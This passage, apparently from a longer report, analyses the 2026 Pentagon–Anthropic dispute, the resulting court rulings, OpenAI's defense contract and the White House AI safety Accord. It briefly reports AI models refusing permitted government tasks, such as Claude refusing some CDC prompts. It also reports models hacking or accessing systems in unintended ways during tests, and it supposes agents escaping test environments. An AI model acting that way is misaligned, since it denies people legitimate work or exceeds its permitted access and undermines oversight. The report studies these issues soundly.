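Michael mainly argued that elected officials should make the rules. He told reporters that he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). In DefenseScoop, he described how surveillance rules are made: Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply. On this view, a company that adds its own restrictions is making military policy without being elected.

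Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that the military faces real operational uncertainty when a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Michael also argued that restrictions with exceptions don't work in practice. When he raised scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a swarm of drones, Anthropic offered an exception for each. According to Fine Day Radio, he replied that he couldn't predict every military use of AI over the next 20 years. A commander with minutes to respond to a missile can't ask a supplier for permission, but Michael says Anthropic told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic has called his account "patently false", according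 to Pirate Wires, while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it.

Whoever is right about the meeting, a contract could address some of these cases in advance, for example by allowing automatic defense against incoming missiles. But it couldn't list every emergency, and the Pentagon would bear the consequences of any omission.

The last part of the Pentagon's case was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, as Michael warned in the March 2 memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify the designation. Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before anyone used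 it in operations.

The Pentagon has a better argument about what happens before delivery. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Removing a restriction from the contract wouldn't necessarily remove the matching refusal from the model, and testers could miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions.

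But the Pentagon has the same problem with every developer, because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether it could trust the company.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to "any lawful use" on the grounds that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

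This kind of surveillance used to be limited by the number of people it required. If an analyst needed a day to compile one person's profile, a million profiles would take 4,000 analysts a year, at 250 working days each. Some of them might object or talk to a journalist. An AI system could do the same work with a handful of people in charge, without any change in the law.

DW reported Amodei's refusal alongside a statement from the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Neither side professed to want the forbidden uses, but they may have meant different things by "surveillance". An "any lawful use" term rules out surveillance that is already illegal but allows surveillance that uses legally purchased data.

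Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and said that fully autonomous ones might become critical to national defense. But he argued that current models made too many mistakes, which would put soldiers and civilians at risk, and could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops do. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

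A supplier could instead warn the military that a product isn't ready and leave the decision to the customer. The armed forces know far more than Anthropic about testing weapons. Anthropic replied that it knows how its own models fail. Amodei told Michael in a January email that the proposed limits came from that knowledge and weren't meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. As models improve, this argument would weaken and the one about surveillance would strengthen.

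Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This answers much of the objection that Anthropic was overriding an elected government, because a company that declines a sale leaves its customer free to buy elsewhere. The answer is weaker when the customer can't switch quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was one of the few models approved for certain classified systems, and that removing it could take months. During that time, the military would have to follow Anthropic's terms, break them or do without Claude.

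### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main wording of the contract it reached on February 27. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", as Hegseth's policy requires. OpenAI nevertheless says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

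| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms after its March 2 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Technical safeguards | The model's training, and monitoring that Anthropic can't see | Cloud access only, with OpenAI's own filters and staff |
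| If the Pentagon breaks the terms | Anthropic has no direct way of finding out | OpenAI may detect it and can end the contract |

The weapons clause adds little to existing rules. It forbids OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could narrow the prohibition without asking OpenAI. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness.

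OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. That is true of the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date for its testing requirements. But the contract's part about human control has no date, and the Pentagon could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

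The original wording on surveillance also relied on existing law and did not mention purchased data. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it on March 2 to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using its services. The amendment addresses Amodei's example and appears to go further than the law. But it covers only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

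OpenAI relies heavily on technical safeguards. The Pentagon accesses OpenAI's models through the cloud, where the company runs and updates classifiers that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. The company says this setup rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. That may be too confident, since a model in a distant data center could control a weapon over a reliable data link.

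These safeguards give OpenAI a much better chance than Anthropic had of noticing a breach. They also weaken the Pentagon's argument about operational danger. If the military feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, it had more reason to worry about a company that runs live filters on its own cloud service than about one that hands over a fixed model. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the principle of lawful use.

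Enforcement is up to the two parties. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, but it would lose a major customer by doing so. A citizen who suspected illegal monitoring would have no obvious way to enforce the terms.

### What each side stood to lose

The $200 million agreement mattered little to Anthropic financially. It was worth at most $100 million a year over two years, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue run rate the company reported in February 2026.

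Exclusion was a far greater threat. Anthropic told the court that if the full restrictions stood, its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars", and that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. A loss of $2 billion, a low estimate, would be 20 times the most the agreement could bring in over a year. Even if Anthropic put the chance of losing that much at only one in four, the expected loss would be $500 million.

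If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, a $2 billion drop in what Anthropic would get without a deal should have led it to make concessions worth $1 billion. But the Pentagon wanted a particular term rather than money, and Anthropic wouldn't trade it away. The company had already given up the restrictions it considered less important.

The dispute quickly hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. PPC Land reports that three deals fell through soon after the announcement, and that the State Department moved its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI.

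Refusing also had benefits. An April court order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), quotes Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Anthropic was "#2 in the App store". The order also quotes his public statement that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. This differs from the estimated loss of billions because the two claims describe different restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, was reassuring customers about the formal letter, which applied only to their work on Pentagon contracts. The larger estimate assumed that the government could also enforce the wider ban.

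The Pentagon could find a good replacement for Claude in the long run, but not within a week, and it was in the middle of major combat operations. Anthropic could have exploited this by threatening to withdraw at once. Instead, Amodei promised to supply Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. A sudden withdrawal would have endangered troops and shown that the Pentagon was right to fear depending on the company.

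OpenAI's agreement made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. OpenAI had previously stayed out of classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the developers to comply. Once one developer signs, the others lose business by holding out, and their refusal no longer keeps the military from getting a capable model.

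OpenAI says it was trying to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Some OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic in court. This support did not restore the leverage Anthropic had lost.

A sufficiently good new model could restore some of Anthropic's bargaining power with the government. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The government could replace Claude for everyday work more easily than it could replace the best available tool for finding software vulnerabilities.

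### Putting the limits into law

Michael's argument that Congress should decide is most persuasive on questions Congress has settled, and it had not settled whether agencies could buy personal data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended, so the purchases remained lawful. An "any lawful use" term would therefore permit them even though a majority of the House had voted to ban them.

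A statute would have advantages over a supplier's terms. It would bind every agency it covered, regardless of supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching. A developer also couldn't bargain it away to win a contract.

The administration issued its own rules in a national security memorandum in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. That wording does not prohibit authorized, lawful purchases of data. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version of that directive.

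Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer that wants to keep restrictions like Anthropic's now risks losing its other government contracts. A future president could change these rules without a vote in Congress.

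## The court rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems even though Anthropic had won in California.

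### Why there were two cases

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, arose from concern in Congress in 2010 that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It lets the secretary of defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies. A company excluded under the 2018 act can seek review of the decision only in the D.C. Circuit.

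| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a company can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
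| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

The differences in wording mattered a great deal, because an American company with a Top Secret clearance is certainly a "person" but is hard to call an adversary. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions on an earlier version of section 3252 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

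### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the section 3252 designation, Trump's February 27 order to federal agencies, and Hegseth's post the same day telling military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. She temporarily blocked all three on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the main facts. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

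Lin found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk. The law also required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the Pentagon's records did not describe any that it had considered. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, and Lin ruled that they were not harmless.

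For its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found direct evidence of the last point in Michael's memorandum, where he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

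The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin decided that the government had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while Anthropic passed security vetting and received praise, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The Pentagon also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin concluded from this that signing the contract would not have protected the company.

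That last inference is the weakest part of her reasoning, since Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 that he would designate it if it refused his terms. The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's criticism or to his refusal, because he criticized the demand and rejected it in the same public statement. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, but it also lists Anthropic's contract terms as a reason. The government probably had both motives, so it mattered a great deal that Lin made it prove what it would have done otherwise.

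The government has more freedom to respond to speech when managing its own employees and contractors than when regulating the public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a ban on unrelated private business goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even if that freedom had applied.

She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had publicly labeled a "Chinese military company". Like Hesai, Anthropic had suffered damage to its reputation and lost its right to compete for government work. An earlier hearing could have helped, since Anthropic would have explained that it can't access a model after delivery.

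The ruling removed the penalties but did not require anyone to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the beginning, refusing on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She joined Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in September.

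Katsas began with the definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress had written the 2018 act to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier had to intend harm to be a supply chain risk. The majority relied on dictionary definitions instead. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

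Neither of those meanings involves a motive. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI disputes, quotes these passages.

The next question was whether anything Anthropic did fitted the definition. Anthropic couldn't alter a version of Claude it had already delivered, but Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon has to take new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them through training.

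The D.C. Circuit used Anthropic's account of how Claude is trained. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told the court that the training makes Claude follow principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The majority thought this training and Claude's earlier refusals made it reasonable to fear that a future version might refuse a military task.

Hegseth also had to show that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The majority accepted that he could make what it called "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor, which would have caused delay and expense.

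The 2018 act normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, but allows a delay when national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic said that Hegseth had not justified the delay. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because an earlier hearing would not have helped Anthropic. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had answered them, and Hegseth had refused to change his mind on June 3. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim about notice, because the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic afterwards.

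The free speech claim failed on causation. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The two courts agreed on more than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which has a narrower definition. The courts came closest to contradicting each other on free speech, but they described Anthropic's speech differently. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for wanting more AI regulation, while Lin asked whether it had punished Anthropic for airing their dispute in public. Quite possibly, the Pentagon did not care about Anthropic's views on regulation but was furious about the publicity.

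### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson reached the opposite conclusion from the same definition. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Courts often assume that a general word at the end of a list refers to things like the ones before it. Henderson therefore thought the definition covered only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the act's legislative history.

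She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Under that reading, the act would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a supplier that honestly states its restrictions and then enforces them.

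### An open restriction compared with sabotage

Sabotage works because the victim does not expect it. A buyer who knows about a restriction can test for it, plan around it or buy something else. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two restrictions for as long as it used Claude, so it is odd to classify them with hidden flaws.

The majority's position is more convincing for refusals that come from training. A commander whose system rejects an order faces the same problem whether or not the developer meant well. Anthropic publishes the principles it trains Claude on, but it can't list every request that Claude will refuse, so these restrictions are only partly public. According to Lawfare, the government argued similarly in California that undisclosed guardrails based on Anthropic's private moral views could endanger troops and civilians.

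But this leaves a gap in the majority's reasoning. It rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, and it upheld the exclusion because of how Anthropic trains its models. Signing an "any lawful use" term would not have changed the training. The best way to connect the two is to argue that a company that won't accept the term is more likely to train its models to refuse. That is plausible, but it depends on whether the Pentagon trusts the supplier, and Lin found that the Pentagon had tied its distrust largely to Anthropic's public statements.

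The text of the act partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, and a supplier can extract data without meaning harm, so the majority had some reason to think that the act did not always require motive. But the majority's reading makes the definition too broad. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software for 500 users and programs it to reject the 501st. The company has controlled the product's design so as to deny its use. No sensible official would call this a supply chain risk, but the definition as the majority reads it doesn't rule it out. The official would still have to decide that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but courts defer most to the executive on that kind of judgment.

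### What a developer can still refuse

Taken together, the rulings leave a much smaller penalty than the one Trump and Hegseth announced in February:

| Use of Claude | As announced on February 27 | After both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| By the Pentagon itself | Banned after six months | Pentagon may exclude it |
| By contractors, in Pentagon work | Banned | Pentagon may forbid it |
| By contractors, in unrelated business | Banned | Allowed |
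| By other federal agencies | Banned, some after six months | Allowed if they choose to buy it |

The D.C. Circuit did not give the Pentagon a way to force Anthropic to supply Claude or retrain it. A developer can still refuse a contract term if it is prepared to lose all its military business, including sales through other contractors. Suppose it earns $100 million a year from its own Pentagon contract and $400 million from contractors who use its models in Pentagon work. If the Pentagon could only cancel the contract, refusing would cost the developer $100 million a year. Under the 2018 act, refusing could cost it $500 million, so the Pentagon can demand much more before refusing becomes the better choice for the developer.

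The cost may be even higher, because contractors may avoid a supplier more thoroughly than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for its accounts isn't breaking any rule, but it may find it simpler to ban Claude completely than to prove that Claude was never used in its military work.

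Accepting the Pentagon's terms doesn't exempt a developer from the definition either. On the majority's reading, OpenAI's trained refusals and cloud filters could also count as controlling a product to deny its use. OpenAI's main protection is its good relations with the Pentagon, which could change with a disagreement or a new defense secretary.

### What the courts can still check

Lin's first order shows how a court can prevent harm by acting quickly. She blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, before most of the feared losses could happen. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months, and the exclusion stayed in force during that time. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September, so even a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent much of the disruption.

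Going to court also forced the government to explain the exclusion. Anthropic first saw Michael's memorandum after it sued. The Pentagon's lawyers then stopped defending his warning that the company could disable Claude during an operation, and relied instead on the changes it could make before delivering a new version. This happened even in the case that Anthropic lost.

The ruling on late notice could weaken the courts' control over procedure. The official who heard Anthropic's objections had already announced in February that "this decision is final". Under the majority's approach, an agency can skip the hearing, hold one later before an official who has already decided, and then cite the result as proof that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The majority had a practical reason, since ordering Hegseth to reconsider a second time would probably have changed nothing. But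 Congress required advance notice so that a supplier could speak before officials had publicly committed themselves.

Lin's free speech ruling is also limited because it depended heavily on what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had put in writing. A more careful administration could punish a critic with a memorandum that mentioned only contract terms, and the company would have much less evidence of retaliation. At the California hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

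### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which would put it before all the court's active judges instead of three. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) sets out the petition's four arguments:

- The majority's definition gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility.
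- Hegseth claimed urgency in a single sentence, and the court should not have excused the missing notice as harmless.
- The Constitution requires notice before a designation like this unless the government shows a particular need to wait. Anthropic says it received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
- The majority found no sign of retaliation despite Hegseth's public attacks on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology".

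The argument about the definition matters most to other developers, because the Pentagon could address the other arguments by giving proper notice and choosing its words more carefully. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports Anthropic on this point, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary when the legislative record suggests that Congress had other threats in mind. Judges disagree about how much weight to give such records, and some would consider only the statute's text. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

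Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but estimating Anthropic's chances would require knowing how often it has left similar rulings alone. Even a rehearing could end with the same result, especially if the judges are reluctant to overrule the Pentagon on a question of military technology.

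The court had not announced a decision on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20, and the exclusion remained in force. If the full court denies the petition, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The government has separately appealed Lin's March 26 order to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

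## The White House Accord and outside audits of AI companies

On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump at the White House. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, also signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

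### What the Accord asks for

The Accord fits on one page, with the signatures on another. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the Accord calls for at companies that train and deploy the most capable models. The Accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

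| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they pursue the intended goals, in training and in use | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, with no date for finishing an audit |
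| Independent committee of the board | Hear from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31 |

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Accountants keep the books, internal auditors test their work, an outside firm examines the results, and a committee of directors hears from all three. This makes it harder for one manager to hide a problem.

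The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had done or tried to do during tests. An audit for secret loyalties would have to come under the general heading of alignment. It could start during training, when the controls already apply.

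The December deadlines come in an awkward order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The directors' committee should review compliance by January 31, the day the standards are due, so its first meeting will probably deal mostly with plans. The meeting date is not firm, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting.

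The committee's independence will vary between companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. At Anthropic, the trust chooses most of the directors. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release, which is more than the Accord calls for.

### What happens if a company breaks its promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The Accord doesn't put anyone in charge of enforcement or give auditors or officials the power to stop a release. An auditor who concludes that a model is dangerous tells the board, which can release the model anyway.

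Trump also said on September 29 that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who would sit on it. On October 4 he announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

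The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days, until February 2027, to prepare its recommendations to the president. It is unclear whether the task force has replaced the board that Trump had in mind. The task force negotiated the December deadlines, which are voluntary, like the Accord itself.

Some breaches would be easy to spot, because from January 1 journalists can ask each company who its auditor is. A shallow audit would be much harder to detect, since outsiders would need to know what the auditor failed to examine.

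Administration officials expect existing law to help with enforcement. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, and others think outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law. For example, an auditor might warn a company's directors in writing that the company can't tell when its AI agents escape from a test environment, while the company keeps telling investors that its controls work. If the agents then cause an expensive accident, shareholders can sue the company for misleading them and use the auditor's warning as evidence.

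This threat is strongest against listed companies, because they must regularly tell investors about their risks. Anthropic is now listed, but OpenAI has delayed its listing. Securities law also compensates investors rather than people a model has harmed. And a company's lawyers may keep the audit narrow so that the auditor has less to put in such a letter.

Consumer law might help too. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the company's public assurances about how it controlled its models. A state could try the same argument against a company that publicly promised to have its controls audited and then didn't.

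### What each side gained

On the day of the signing, opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The government already had a voluntary review process. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing models before release, 17 months after revoking President Biden's reporting requirements (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The Commerce Department manages these reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

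Companies have more reason to accept voluntary limits when they expect Congress to impose stricter ones. Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million a year, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress will pass it. If voluntary measures would remove that chance, they are worth up to $200 million a year to the company. If a failed bill lowers the chance to 10%, they are worth at most $50 million. The Accord lets companies decide how much to spend on their controls, so they could do less if legislation becomes less likely, without anyone changing the text.

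Some of that threat remains because of public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. With the midterm elections five weeks away, the Accord let Trump respond to these worries without new rules that might slow the industry down.

It probably also helped him manage a divided administration. Curi reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight. Trump's adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow the companies or reduce competition. Both sides could accept a deal that included audits but no regulator.

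The companies got the president's public support for building data centers quickly. Many communities oppose data centers because of their electricity use and effect on utility bills. Standing in front of the executives, Trump said the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". Some of them also had political ties to him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes it harder to see the Accord as a tough bargain between opponents, though it doesn't show that anyone bought lenient terms.

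The Accord also gives the companies a chance to shape later legislation. It says turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Legislators who want to act quickly may copy what the companies have already agreed on.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered Congress their own proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint in June that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Khan (2026) says in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". Anthropic's draft bill leaked in the fall. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better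 than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Amodei replied to Calvin that the company had argued for a stronger version of California's AI law than the state passed. He also called the Accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks seemed much more satisfied and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

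### What makes an audit independent

An auditor that relies on a company for income has a reason to please it. Financial auditors have the same problem, so US law requires a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire a listed company's auditor and set the auditor's pay. AI developers could adopt that rule. They could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, so that an auditor wouldn't lose its next job by writing a harsh report.

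Access matters as much as money. An auditor who reads only the company's own report can find mistakes in its reasoning but is unlikely to discover what the company left out. To find omissions, the auditor needs to see raw records, question staff and test models, preferably without announcing in advance what it will look for.

An audit benefits people outside the company only if the auditor has the right to publish it. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three most critical, the public sees seven fairly good ones and never learns about the others. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as details that would help someone get around their safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to let the company redact these secrets but allow the auditor to disclose that material was removed and say whether it affected the conclusions.

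A bad audit finding may have little effect, as a review by METR shows. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

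METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do research by itself in the most important fields. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6, so the criticism couldn't have delayed its release.

### METR's review of the August risk report

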